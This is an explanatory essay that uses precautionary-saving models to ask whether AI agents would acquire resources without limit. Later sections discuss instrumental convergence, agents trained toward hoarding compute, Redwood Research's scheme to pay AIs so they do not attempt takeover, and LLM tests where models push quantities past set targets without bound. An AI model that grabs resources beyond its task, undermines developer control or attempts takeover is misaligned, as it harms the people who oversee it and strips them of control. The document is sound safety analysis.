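# What models of precautionary saving say about how much an AI agent would acquire

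## How a saver with uncertain income comes to want a finite reserve

Precautionary saving is saving that people do because their future income is uncertain. Economists have modeled it mathematically, mostly since around 1990. One result is that a household that fears losing its income, but would rather consume sooner than later, builds a reserve up to a certain size and then stops adding to it.

A claim about advanced AI, known as instrumental convergence, seems to point the other way. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable AI system with almost any goal would try to acquire more resources unless its designers took steps to prevent this. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, including resources, because those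 means help with nearly everything. An AI agent here is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by acting on its surroundings. Like the household, such an agent has a use for more resources and faces an uncertain future, but the household stops accumulating at some point. Whether the agent would also stop depends on which features of the household make it stop and whether the agent shares them.

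### The saving problem

The household lives through an endless series of years. Each year it receives some income, adds this to what it already holds, and decides how much to consume. Whatever it keeps earns a return and is available the next year together with that year's income. Stachurski and Toda (2019), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, write the problem in its standard form. The household chooses its consumption to maximise

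E[u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …]

subject to

next year's resources = R × (this year's resources − consumption) + next year's income.

Here c is consumption, the resources used up now in a way the household itself values, and u(c) is the utility it gets from them. E is the average over everything that might happen to income. The discount factor β is the weight on utility one year later relative to utility now, so at β = 0.90 next year's utility counts nine tenths as much as this year's. The household's reserve is what it keeps, and the return R is what one unit of the reserve becomes after a year, which is 1.04 at 4 per cent interest.

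In these models, income is set outside the household's control. The household cannot work harder for more income or take more of it, and it has no insurance against losing it. This assumption is easy to overlook for households, because their wages are mostly out of their control in the short run, but it matters much more for an agent that can acquire resources itself.

One condition does most of the work. Suppose the household consumes slightly less this year. Per unit, it gives up the marginal utility u′(c), which is the utility of the last bit consumed. Next year each unit has grown to R units, each worth u′(c′) at next year's consumption c′, and the household weights all of that by β. If the two sides differed, it could do better by shifting some consumption from one year to the other. At the best plan, therefore,

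u′(c) = βR · E[u′(c′)].

Economists call this first-order condition the Euler equation.

### Risk aversion, prudence and impatience

A risk-averse household prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same average because its marginal utility falls as consumption rises, so losing a unit hurts more than gaining a unit helps. Falling marginal utility does not fully explain why people save against risk.

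For a household whose marginal utility is 1/c², where c is consumption, an extra unit next year is worth 1 if the household is certain to consume 1. If it is equally likely to consume 0.5 or 1.5, the extra unit is worth 4 in the bad case and 0.44 in the good one, or about 2.2 on average (own arithmetic). Average consumption is still 1, but the expected value of an extra unit has more than doubled. A household whose marginal utility is the straight line 2 − c is also risk-averse. But for this household an extra unit is worth 1.5 in the bad case and 0.5 in the good one, which averages 1, the same as under certainty, so it has no reason to save more when the future gets riskier.

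The difference comes from the shape of the marginal utility curve. The curve 1/c² is convex, so it rises increasingly steeply as consumption nears zero, and bad outcomes dominate the average. In 1990 the economist Miles Kimball called the resulting tendency to save "prudence". He measured it by −u‴/u″, which compares the curvature of marginal utility with its slope (Toda 2026, *Conditional Impatience and Concavity of Consumption Functions*).

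Most of the literature uses constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility functions, in which marginal utility is c^(−ρ) and the coefficient ρ sets how fast it falls. The household with marginal utility 1/c² has ρ = 2. For these functions, Kimball's measure of prudence is (ρ + 1)/c. It falls as consumption rises, so a given risk worries a rich household less than a poor one.

Impatience simply means that β is below 1. Its effect shows up most clearly when there is no risk at all. The Euler equation then makes consumption change each year by the factor

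P = (βR)^(1/ρ).

If βR is below 1, so is P, and the household plans to let its consumption shrink over time because the interest it earns does not fully offset its preference for consuming sooner. This is the simple form of the impatience condition, for income that does not grow. A household can discount the future and still not meet this condition. With β = 0.98 and 4 per cent interest, βR is about 1.02, so the household would rather postpone consumption. Carroll and Shanker (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, distinguish several conditions of this type and recommend that economists specify which kind of patience they mean whenever they use the word.

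### Why the reserve settles

Deaton (1991), in *Saving and Liquidity Constraints*, studied consumers who could not borrow and whose income varied at random from year to year. When these consumers were relatively impatient, they held assets as a buffer stock, which protected their consumption when income was low. Carroll (1992) found by numerical methods that this behavior does not depend on a ban on borrowing. A household that might have no income at all chooses not to borrow, since it could end up with nothing to live on.

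If an impatient household with uncertain income has almost no savings, its consumption will collapse if its income fails next year. That risk makes savings extremely valuable, so the household saves despite its impatience. As the reserve grows, the threatened fall in consumption gets smaller and the precautionary motive weakens, while impatience stays the same. The target reserve is the level of savings at which impatience and the precautionary motive exactly offset each other. The household saves when its reserve is below the target and spends the excess when it is above. Carroll's *Buffer-Stock Saving and the Life Cycle/Permanent Income Hypothesis* states that this behaviour emerges when consumers with substantial income uncertainty are sufficiently impatient.

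Stachurski and Toda prove that when βR is below 1, a wealthy household consumes more than the interest on its wealth. Apart from new income, its wealth then shrinks by a roughly constant proportion each year, so the effect of old windfalls fades. If income has an upper limit, wealth therefore has one too.

### A worked example

Carroll and Toche (2009), in *A Tractable Model of Buffer Stock Saving*, reduced the problem to a case that can be solved by hand, by allowing only one kind of bad event. In a simplified form of their model, a household has an income of 1 a year. Each year there is a probability q that the income stops for good and nothing replaces it. Utility is CRRA. The task is to find the reserve a*, in years of income, that the household would hold steady while its income lasts.

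Start with a household that has just lost its income. It faces no further risk, so its consumption changes by the factor P each year. Its savings have to pay for c this year, Pc next year, P²c the year after, and so on. With interest at R, the cost of that whole stream today is c/(1 − P/R). Its savings have grown from a to Ra by the time the loss arrives, so it can afford

consumption after the loss = (1 − P/R) × Ra = (R − P)a.

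This step requires P to be smaller than R. Carroll and Toche call consumers who don't meet this condition "pathologically patient" because they would hoard any extra resources to spend even more in the distant future.

Now take a household that still has its income and sits exactly at the target. Its reserve does not change, so it consumes its income and the interest, no more and no less:

consumption before the loss = 1 + (R − 1)a.

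If it keeps its income, it will consume the same amount next year. Writing c for that amount, the Euler equation becomes

c^(−ρ) = βR × { (1 − q) × c^(−ρ) + q × [(R − P)a]^(−ρ) }.

Dividing both sides by c^(−ρ) and rearranging gives the ratio between consumption before and after the loss:

c / [(R − P)a] = K, where K = [1 + (1/(βR) − 1)/q]^(1/ρ).

K is the fall in consumption that the household will tolerate at its target. A value of 2 means that it accepts having to live on half as much if the worst happens. Putting the two expressions for consumption into this ratio gives 1 + (R − 1)a = K(R − P)a, and solving for a gives the target:

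**a\* = 1 / [(R − P)K − (R − 1)]**

Carroll and Toche's exact formula gives the same result when income growth is zero. But they raise the pay of those who keep their jobs by just enough to leave expected income unchanged, so a higher q only adds risk. Here pay stays at 1, so a higher q also lowers the household's expected income.

With R = 1.04, ρ = 2 and q = 0.02, the formula gives these values (own arithmetic):

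| Discount factor β | Target reserve, in years of income | Yearly consumption at the target | Yearly consumption just after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.6 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 8.9 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.94 | 28.5 | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| 0.96 | 416 | 17.6 | 17.0 |
| 1/1.04 (about 0.9615) | no finite value | – | – |

The baseline is the household with β = 0.90, which builds up savings of almost nine years of income and keeps them at that level. If its income then stops, its consumption drops by a little more than half and afterwards declines by about 3 per cent a year.

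Once its reserve reaches the target, the household still collects its income of 1 every year, plus 0.36 in interest, but it uses up all of it, so the reserve stops growing. It would still accept a raise, because its utility rises with every further unit, and if its income doubled, its target would double as well. The model assumes that the household cannot control its income, so it does not predict how much the household would take if it could choose.

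### What makes the reserve large, and what makes it finite

More risk means a larger reserve. Carroll found that changes in the expected probability of bad events such as unemployment have a major effect on current saving, and the formula shows the same effect. For the baseline household, raising the yearly risk q from 0.02 to 0.05 raises the target from 8.9 to about 14 years of income. Even a yearly risk of one in a thousand justifies a reserve of about 1.8 years of income, because a household that lost its income with no savings would have nothing to consume ever again. As q goes to zero, so does the target (own arithmetic).

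However high the probability q gets, the baseline household's target never exceeds 28.6 years of income. Carroll and Shanker show that, whatever the income risk, a household always consumes at least the fraction 1 − P/R of the resources in hand. For the baseline household this is about 7 per cent, more than the 3.8 per cent that interest would replace. The household therefore starts the next year with at most P times its previous resources, or about 97 per cent of them, interest included, plus the new income of 1. Once its resources exceed 1/(1 − P), or 30.7, they must fall. Subtracting the year's income and the interest leaves a reserve of 28.6 (own arithmetic). This limit depends on β, R and ρ, but not on q.

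Patience, by contrast, can raise the target without limit. Moving β from 0.90 to 0.96 multiplies the target by 47, and at a slightly higher β there is no finite target at all. At βR = 1 the household no longer wants its consumption to shrink over time, so nothing offsets its precautionary motive. However much it has saved, losing its income would still leave it worse off, so it saves a little more. Above βR = 1 it would keep saving even with a perfectly safe income, because each unit it holds back buys enough extra consumption later to be worth the wait. Toda cites an earlier proof by Gary Chamberlain and Charles Wilson that consumption in this case grows without bound, which requires the household to accumulate without bound.

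So risk makes the household want a reserve and, at a given level of patience, determines its size, while impatience keeps the reserve finite.

Falling marginal utility does not explain why savers stop at a finite reserve. Every household in the table has ρ = 2, so the value of a further unit falls at the same rate for each of them, yet their targets range from 2.6 years of income to no limit. A steeper fall can even make the reserve larger. With β = 0.90 and q = 0.02, the target is about 2.4 years of income at ρ = 1, 8.9 at ρ = 2 and 24 at ρ = 4 (own arithmetic). Prudence is not the only reason for this increase, since in the CRRA family a higher ρ also makes the household less willing to let its consumption decline over time. Still, if diminishing returns were what made savers stop, we would expect the target to fall as ρ rises.

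A high return can also offset impatience. Carroll found that saving hardly responds to the interest rate in his buffer-stock model, and at ordinary rates the target in the worked example changes only modestly. With β = 0.90, it rises from 8.0 years of income at 2 per cent interest to 8.9 at 4 per cent. But it reaches about 15 years at 8 per cent and about 35 at 10 per cent, and just above 11 per cent, βR reaches 1 and the target disappears (own arithmetic). Households rarely find a safe investment that pays 11 per cent, but that doesn't settle whether an AI agent would.

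A finite target can also offer little reassurance. The household with β = 0.96 has a target of 416 years of income, at which point nearly all its consumption would come from interest. Even if it consumed nothing along the way, it would need more than 73 years of unbroken income to reach that level. At q = 0.02, fewer than one household in four keeps its income that long (own arithmetic). An observer would see most of these households save for as long as their income lasts, without ever reaching the target.

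### Growing income and other risks

The worked example holds income constant until the day it stops. When income grows, the household instead aims for a target ratio of resources to permanent income, which is income with temporary ups and downs taken out. Carroll and Shanker prove that, under suitable conditions, a unique target exists. In the simplest case, the impatience condition then requires P to be below the yearly growth factor of income rather than below 1.

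This includes some quite patient savers. With β = 0.98, R = 1.04 and ρ = 2, βR is above 1 and P is about 1.01, so a household with constant income would accumulate for ever. If its income grows by 2 per cent a year, it has a target ratio of reserves to income, so in the long run its reserve also grows by 2 per cent a year (own arithmetic).

An individual household may not have even a target ratio of wealth to income. Carroll and Shanker give an example with very large permanent shocks to income, in which no household has a target ratio, although the population's total wealth keeps pace with its total income. The households whose ratio drifts upwards are mostly those whose income has fallen, and they make up less and less of the total.

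The kind of risk also matters. In the extreme case, a saver loses all income permanently and has only the reserve to live on. Deaton's consumers faced ordinary good and bad years, and they held buffers too. But as Carroll and Shanker note, he also found that impatient consumers whose only shocks were permanent changes in income would end up with almost no savings. This is probably because a reserve can cover a bad year's shortfall but cannot replace a permanently lower wage, so these consumers adjust their spending.

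Savers may also not know how long good or bad conditions tend to last. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) models savers who learn this from experience. If they initially think conditions might be less persistent than they really are, they perceive more risk and build larger buffers. Learning the truth weakens their precautionary motive, but they hold the extra wealth for a long time. The model still requires a condition that keeps discounted returns from growing explosively. This condition generalizes the requirement that βR be below 1 and allows βR to exceed 1 in some periods.

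Savers still want a finite reserve under most changes to the income process and to the exact form of utility. For utility, Stachurski and Toda require only that relative risk aversion stay within bounds at high consumption. But their result also assumes that savers live forever, earn a safe return and have a constant discount factor. They give examples in which dropping any one of these assumptions produces a population with a few fortunes far larger than differences in income would explain. The most obvious case is a return that varies by luck, because a run of good years multiplies what a saver already has.

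### From the household to an AI agent

The mathematics does not require the saver to be human. Carroll and Toche suggest that it could, for example, be a country that depends on a single export whose price might collapse, or a firm whose manager is risk-neutral and so cares only about averages. Such a firm may still build a reserve if losing a line of business would make it more expensive to borrow. The rising cost of borrowing then plays the same role as convex marginal utility does for a household. An agent could therefore behave prudently without having a household's tastes, because its circumstances make running short disproportionately harmful.

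For an AI agent, each part of the model needs a counterpart, and some of the candidates below fit better than others.

| Part of the model | In a household | Candidate in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption (c) | Spending on things it enjoys | Using up compute, money or energy now in a way the objective itself values |
| Curvature of utility (ρ) | Each further unit matters less | How quickly the objective gains less from each further unit |
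| Discount factor (β) | Preferring sooner to later | The weight the agent puts on later results |
| Return (R) | Interest on savings | What a unit of money, compute or access becomes if the agent keeps it, including any loss of value |
| Income | A wage it cannot change | Budgets, compute allocations and payments, plus whatever the agent can obtain by its own efforts |
| Uninsurable shock (probability q) | Losing the wage for good | Losing funding or access that no contract, backup or trading partner will make good |
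| Reserve (a) | Savings | Money, compute, energy or access held back for later use |
| Endless horizon | No planned end | No deadline or shutdown; otherwise, whatever the objective assigns to the state of the world afterwards |

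## What would count as consumption for an AI agent

A household draws down its savings to consume, and money left in the bank until next year can't buy this year's dinners. This forgone consumption is the opportunity cost of holding a reserve, and without it even an impatient household would have no reason to save less. An AI agent's reserve has an opportunity cost only if some use of the resources now yields value, by the agent's own objective, that keeping them would not.

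Much of what an agent uses up does not count as consumption under this test. Consider an agent that stores energy in batteries and runs on its own servers. Cooling and repairs use resources every day, but the agent's objective assigns no value to them. This upkeep is depreciation, which the saving model includes in the return R. If the batteries lose 3 per cent of their charge each month, R is 0.97 a month. That makes storage less attractive than consumption, but an agent with nothing to consume still prefers 97 units next month to none. Upkeep alone limits a reserve only where storing one more unit uses up more than that unit will be worth.

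Investment doesn't count as consumption either. An agent that spends its whole budget on chips, or on training a better planner, has only changed the form in which it holds its resources. In the model's terms it has saved everything, although an observer watching its account would see heavy spending. The same computation can be consumption for one agent and investment for another. For example, proving a theorem is consumption if the agent's objective counts theorems, but investment if the agent needs the theorem to design a faster chip.

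### Objectives that value a flow

Some objectives give the agent credit for what it does in each period, such as the customer requests it answers or the paperclips it makes that day. These are the most similar to the household's objective, because compute that the agent saves for later doesn't answer any requests today.

But a flow alone does not reproduce the household's behavior. Suppose the objective gives one point per paperclip and weights next year's points by β. One unit of resources makes one clip, and a unit kept for a year becomes 1.04 units. At β = 0.90, waiting turns one point into 0.94, so the agent makes all its clips at once. At β = 0.98, waiting turns one point into 1.02, so the agent keeps everything and faces the same choice a year later (own arithmetic). The agent has no target reserve between these extremes. It also has no precautionary motive, since a clip is worth one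 point in good and bad years alike. It would want a buffer only if its objective made a very bad period disproportionately harmful, as an outage is for an agent that runs an emergency phone line.

How the objective adds up the periods also matters. "As many paperclips as possible in total" gives a clip made in ten years the same weight as one made today. If resources grow when kept, the agent gets more clips by waiting, so it will put off making them for as long as it safely can, even though the objective sounds like a flow.

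### Objectives that value only an end state

Suppose the operators of a trading agent score it only on its account balance at a fixed date ten years away. Before that date, spending helps only if it raises the final balance. The marginal utility of consuming now, the left side of the household's Euler equation, is zero, so the agent has no reason to consume instead of saving. At 4 per cent interest, 100 units grow to 148 by the deadline, and every withdrawal before then lowers the score (own arithmetic).

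Impatience doesn't change this. If the agent discounts each year by β, it multiplies the value of every plan by the same β¹⁰, so their ranking stays the same. An agent with β = 0.50 would hoard exactly as much as one with β = 0.99. Discounting would matter only if the agent could influence when the scoring happens.

An agent can keep everything it has until the end without wanting to acquire ever more. If its objective is for a certain bridge to be standing at the deadline, it has no reason to use up leftover steel and little reason to seek more, except to guard against a collapse. It may leave its reserve untouched for years while acquiring almost nothing. The trading agent, by contrast, gains from every additional unit it can get.

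### Objectives that value resources themselves

Economists needed this kind of objective to explain the wealth of the very rich. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, started from a model in which households save for their own future consumption under realistic uncertainty. It predicted too much wealth for the typical American household and far too little for the richest. Making the households slightly more impatient corrected the first error. But even when Carroll made them much more patient, their wealth fell far short of what the top 1 per cent held in the survey data. The model also implied that rich people would be spending down their wealth at a fair pace by age 80, but the data showed no noticeable decline.

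Saving for heirs did not explain the gap either. Only 2 per cent of the richest households called leaving an inheritance their most important reason to save, and essentially none of the wealthy elderly without children reported spending more than their income. Each survey covered only a few hundred very wealthy households, so some of these comparisons rest on small numbers. Carroll concluded that in the simplest model that fits the facts, people either value wealth as an end in itself or get services from unspent wealth, such as power or status, with the same effect on behavior. In *Wealth and the Capitalist Spirit*, Francis (2007) later simulated a population in which some people accumulate wealth for its own sake, and obtained a wealth distribution about as skewed as the American one.

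In Carroll's model, a person divides lifetime resources between consumption c and wealth w. Consumption gives CRRA utility with coefficient ρ, and wealth gives (w + γ)^(1−α)/(1 − α), where γ is a constant and α sets how fast the value of further wealth falls. At the best division, one more unit is worth the same in either use:

c^(−ρ) = (w + γ)^(−α).

With ρ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 1, someone with 1 unit consumes all of it, someone with 11 consumes 3 and keeps 8, and someone with 109 consumes 10 and keeps 99 (own arithmetic). Each additional unit of wealth is worth less than the last, but the value of additional consumption falls faster, so people save nearly every additional unit.

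A small taste for wealth can also remove the target reserve. The household with β = 0.90, R = 1.04 and ρ = 2 has no precautionary reason to save if its income of 1 is perfectly safe. Suppose it also gets a little utility each year from its reserve a, equal to 0.1 × ln(a + 1). Keeping one more unit then adds 0.1/(a + 1) in utility. By waiting a year to consume that unit, the household loses (1 − βR)/c², or 0.064/c², where c is 1 + 0.04a if the reserve stays level. The gain and loss are equal at a reserve of about 0.6 years of income and again at about 349. A household that starts below 349 moves toward 0.6, while one that starts above 349 accumulates without limit, because it already consumes so much that it loses almost no utility by waiting (own arithmetic).

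The two households have the same objective and impatience, and differ only in starting wealth. If an AI agent had an objective of this form, the modest reserves it kept when it had few resources would be poor evidence of what it would do with many.

Training could lead an agent to value resources in themselves. Developers reward it for completing tasks, and many tasks go better if the agent first obtains extra compute, money or access. Training then strengthens whatever in the model led to those steps, which could be a judgment that a particular task needs more compute or a general pull toward getting more. An agent with such a pull might always reserve somewhat more compute than its work requires. This is a hypothesis, and ordinary caution would produce much the same behavior. Carroll's data similarly don't separate people who love wealth from people who value the power it brings.

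An agent that values only what it holds at each date would consume nothing, because using up a unit would forfeit its value this year and in every later year. Impatience could still make such an agent reluctant to invest now for later growth, but would never make it run down its reserve.

### Objectives that can be satisfied

Other objectives have a level at which the agent has enough. Some have a set point, like a thermostat, so having too much is a failure just as having too little is. Others are fully met at some level, and anything beyond it adds nothing.

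*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) expresses a set-point objective by raising the distance between the agent's state and an ideal state to a power q of at least 1, then taking the negative. For consumption c, a set point s and q = 2, this gives the quadratic utility function −(s − c)². Its marginal utility is linear, as it was for the household in the previous section that had no reason to save more when the future got riskier. If βR = 1, the Euler equation reduces to c = E[c′], so the plan depends only on the average of next year's consumption.

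Suppose the set point is 10, the agent has 8 units now and expects 6 next period, and there is no interest or discounting. It saves 1 unit now and consumes 7 in each period. Now suppose next period's income is equally likely to be 2 or 10. With 1 unit saved, the agent consumes either 3 or 11 next period, which still averages 7, so it still saves 1, although the risk makes it worse off. A household with marginal utility 1/c² would also save 1 unit if its income were certain, but would save about 2.3 under the same risk (own arithmetic).

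This result depends on the surplus being harmful. In the good case the agent consumes 11, which overshoots its set point, and the quadratic objective penalises 11 as much as 9. If the agent could discard the surplus, an extra unit in the good case would be worthless instead of harmful, and the agent would save 1⅓ units. For an agent below its set point, risk also increases saving if the power q is above 2, because marginal utility is then convex, and reduces it if q is between 1 and 2 (own arithmetic).

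An objective that can be completely satisfied can keep an agent's reserve finite even if the agent is not impatient. If an agent can use at most 10 units a year, the interest on 250 units at 4 per cent would cover that use for ever, even if the agent lost all its income (own arithmetic). The argument needs a safe, positive return, because a reserve that decays will eventually run out, however large it is. It also ignores the possibility that more resources might protect the 250 units or make it more certain that the agent's objective stays satisfied. And it applies only to agents whose whole objective can be completely satisfied. *Instrumental Convergence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence with a great many preferences, some of them so open-ended that more resources would always be useful.

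### From resources to value

Few objectives mention resources at all. They concern paperclips or theorems, and the agent has to turn its resources into these. If w units of resources produce an output f(w), and the objective values that output at v, the value of the resources is v(f(w)). The marginal value of resources is then

v′(f(w)) × f′(w).

It can fall because the goal v flattens, or because the world f gives less and less output per unit.

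For a simple paperclip maker, neither one flattens. Each tonne of steel makes the same number of clips and each clip earns the same credit, so the billionth tonne is worth as much as the first. Returns diminish quickly for an agent that wants to prove one particular theorem. Suppose each 1,000 hours of computing has a 50 per cent chance of finding the proof if the earlier hours failed. The first 1,000 hours raise the chance of success from zero to 50 per cent, and the tenth 1,000 hours add only about 0.1 percentage points (own arithmetic). The proof has a fixed value in the agent's objective, so the diminishing returns come entirely from f.

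It matters whether the curvature comes from f or v, because f can change while the objective stays the same. If steel runs short, the paperclip maker gets little from further effort until it finds a new source. Curvature in v would remain after that discovery. The function f can also curve upward. For example, a half-built chip factory produces nothing, so the last units of funding are worth more than the first, and an agent with half the money it needs might prefer a gamble to a sure sum.

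Steeply diminishing returns don't give the agent a form of consumption, either. The theorem prover has no other use for its computers, so it will run them even for a gain of 0.1 points or less. It will stop seeking more only if getting more would set back its own objective.

Carl Shulman made a more hopeful argument, based on how different goals value resources. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argued that the drives Omohundro described are less dangerous in AIs that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. He suggested that if robustly safe AI proved infeasible, developers could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demand for resources people could easily satisfy. He developed the idea with Anna Salamon, who presented it at the AGI-11 conference in 2011 and described the work as mostly his. Both then worked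 at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the transcript of her talk (MIRI, 2014).

In their talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon and Shulman considered AIs that value copies of a particular genome, up to a maximum of n. If n is small, such an AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of all of it, because a trillionth already holds n copies. If the universe has room for just n copies, the AI prefers the gamble. Salamon reported "some argument" that most AI systems people could design have goals with strongly diminishing returns, so the drive for resources is general but "sublinear". Shulman's abstract for the talk, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, claimed more strongly that diverse objectives lead to risk aversion over resources, with only a narrow class of exceptions.

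The talk also covered the case where n is far larger than the universe can hold. The AI might then bet everything on a tiny chance, say 10⁻²⁰, that unusual physics gives access to vastly more resources. If success would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies, that chance could be worth more than anything ordinary physics offers. Salamon argued that even this AI may be fairly risk-averse, because twice as much of the universe would not double its ability to do physics experiments. The curvature here comes from f. But the AI would still put everything it could get into the experiments, so a sublinear drive need not be small.

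The claim about most designs is also hard to assess. The ten-minute talk gave no way of counting possible designs, and training might produce a very unrepresentative sample of them. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes deliberately training AIs to have diminishing returns, which would not depend on that count.

### Paying AIs what they can cheaply be given

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, published in March 2026, applies the idea of satiation to AIs that have picked up unintended preferences in training. The post compares such preferences to hunger. People will lie or steal if that is the only way to eat, but hunger causes little trouble when they can get food honestly. The post's leading example is an AI that wants a high reward, the score developers use in training, for its current task. Developers can easily give it that score. They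 can even compute the change the score would make to the model without applying it to the deployed version.

To find out how much is enough, the developers offer the AI a choice on a real task. It can take a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work, or a 99 per cent chance of the cheap outcome it wants most and a 1 per cent chance of a neutral one. They adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent, then pay S on every task unless they catch the AI undermining their control. If all its unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeds 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. An AI that is 90 per cent confident they will keep paying would need a chance of more than 89 per cent, and one that is 50 per cent confident would need only about 50 per cent (own arithmetic).

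In the saving model, each task is a separate period with its own full level, and nothing the AI saves from one task is useful in the next. The procedure assumes this independence. It would not work for an AI that wants developers to store its weights (the numbers that make up the model) permanently, because they can't both grant and refuse that wish in repeated honest trials. Preferences that sound similar can also differ in how easy they are to satisfy. If an AI wants reward only for the long-term power it brings, developers can't safely give it what it wants.

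Redwood Research raises several objections to its own proposal. An AI that already has its reward may stop trying when its code fails the tests for the tenth time. More training could restore its effort, but might also teach it to be dissatisfied with the reward, putting the level at which it has enough out of reach. Satisfying the AI's easily satisfied preferences could also leave more dangerous ones to guide its behavior. If nine tenths of its motivation is easily satisfied and one tenth is ambitious, satisfying the nine tenths leaves the ambitious part to guide most of what it does, apart from its fear of losing the reward. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to restrain AIs vastly more powerful than humanity.

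It may be harder to find out what an AI wants than to pay for it. When the author tried a version of the choice in two conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, the model generally denied having such preferences, although it reluctantly accepted a charity donation in one of them. The post leaves open how far to believe these answers, and two conversations are too few to show whether the method works.

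A reply, *We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs*, proposes deliberately giving an AI a harmless preference. Its example is the time a tungsten cube spends on a particular desk, discounted at 21 per cent a year, so that half the total value falls in the first three years. Satisfying this preference would not interfere with training, as using reward as compensation might. But the reply concedes that AIs will crave reward anyway, so it may be better to strengthen that craving than to add another. The cube preference is a flow with a maximum level, since the cube is either on the desk or not, and the discounting limits how much the agent would give up to keep it there in the distant future.

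### Do language models stop at a set point?

These proposals assume that an AI with a bounded goal will behave in a bounded way. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) examines whether runaway optimisation, a familiar worry about agents that learn from reward, also occurs in large language models. The accompanying paper, *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), uses long-running tests with simplified observations. In one test, the model has to use a resource sustainably. In two others, it has to keep one quantity, or several at once, near a target, and too much counts as a failure.

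In a fourth test, the model has several goals with no upper limit, each with diminishing returns, so it does best by balancing them. For example, if each of two goals is worth the square root of the units the model puts into it, splitting 100 units evenly scores 14.1, while putting them all into one goal scores 10 (own arithmetic).

The models often began well, but in some runs they later began increasing a single quantity without limit, although the task called for a target or a balance. These failures followed recognisable patterns, so they were probably not random errors. Short tests would have missed them.

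However, a set point in a task description differs from one in the model's own objective. A model might overshoot because something in it favors more, or because it falls into repeating its earlier actions over a long run, and we can't tell which from the behavior alone. Either cause would be a problem for a developer who hopes to limit an agent's intake by writing a target into its instructions. The paper first appeared in September 2025, so its results may not carry over to the models of late 2026.

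## What would make an AI agent impatient

An agent that has something to consume may still accumulate without limit. The household stops accumulating because it is impatient, but an AI agent might not be. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, also uses a discount factor, but that number need not describe how patient the trained system is.

### Three things called discounting

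In the saving model, β represents a preference for earlier value. An AI agent would have this preference if, for example, under its objective, a theorem proved next year were worth nine tenths as much as one proved today.

An agent may also hurry because its current task is losing value. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is worthless the day after. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), which compares decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, classes such perishability as a hazard, separate from intrinsic impatience. Perishability need not discourage an agent from building a reserve. Suppose an answer to a customer loses half its value every hour, but next year's customers count as much as today's. A support agent with this objective will answer quickly, yet any compute it saves can answer a fresh request next year at full value, so β is 1 for its reserve. Staleness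 discourages saving only when the agent has an aging task and expects no new ones. An observer could easily mistake one case for the other because, as the paper shows, a reward that grows more slowly has the same effect on behavior as faster discounting.

The discount factor in a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually written γ, is part of the training procedure. To calculate an action's credit, the algorithm multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. Tannira and Bettencourt note that the field mostly treats γ as a setting chosen for computational convenience.

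After training, a system keeps only what it has learned, which need not include γ. Suppose every training task ends after 50 steps, with a reward for a correct answer. At γ = 0.99, the algorithm gives that reward a weight of about 0.61 at the first step (own arithmetic). A system that cares about correct answers only if they come soon would score as well in training as one that doesn't care when they come, but the two might act very differently if someone gave them a year.

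The discount factor γ does shape a deployed agent's choices in some systems, because they choose each action by consulting a learned estimate of discounted future reward. A low γ also limits what training teaches directly. With γ at 0.99 per step, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 0.00004 of an immediate one (own arithmetic), so training barely reinforces building a reserve that will be needed that far ahead. A language model could still have learned to plan that far ahead from human writing about saving.

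### The length of a step

Even where γ describes an agent's preferences, it means little until we know how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.99, the weights 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … add up to 100, the same total as if the agent gave full weight to the first 100 steps and none to later ones. This sum, 1/(1 − γ), is called the effective horizon.

| Length of one step | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 | Weight on value one year later |
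|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | practically 0 |
| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes | practically 0 |
| 1 day | 100 days | 0.026 |
| 1 month | 8 years 4 months | 0.89 |

(own arithmetic)

To match the baseline household's β of 0.90 a year, an agent with daily steps would need a γ of about 0.9997, and an agent that acts ten times a second would need about 0.9999999997 (own arithmetic). Faster hardware can therefore make an agent less patient. If it keeps the same γ per step but takes ten times as many steps a day, it discounts each day much more heavily, while its savings earn the same daily interest as before.

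The return R and the discount factor γ must cover the same period. An agent with γ = 0.99 per day would gain from waiting only if it earned more than 1 per cent a day. Few investments offer that for long, so this agent would count as impatient in almost any setting. With γ = 0.99 per month, a return of about 13 per cent a year would be enough (own arithmetic).

### What an AI agent could earn by waiting

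No value of β makes an agent impatient at every return. The baseline household, with β = 0.90, loses its target once a safe investment pays more than about 11 per cent, because βR then exceeds 1. At R = 1.15, βR is 1.035. An agent with the same preferences that lives only on its savings and earns that 15 per cent for certain consumes about 11.5 per cent of its resources each year, and the rest grows to 1.7 per cent more than it started the year with (own arithmetic). Its resources therefore grow for ever, even though it still discounts the future at the same rate.

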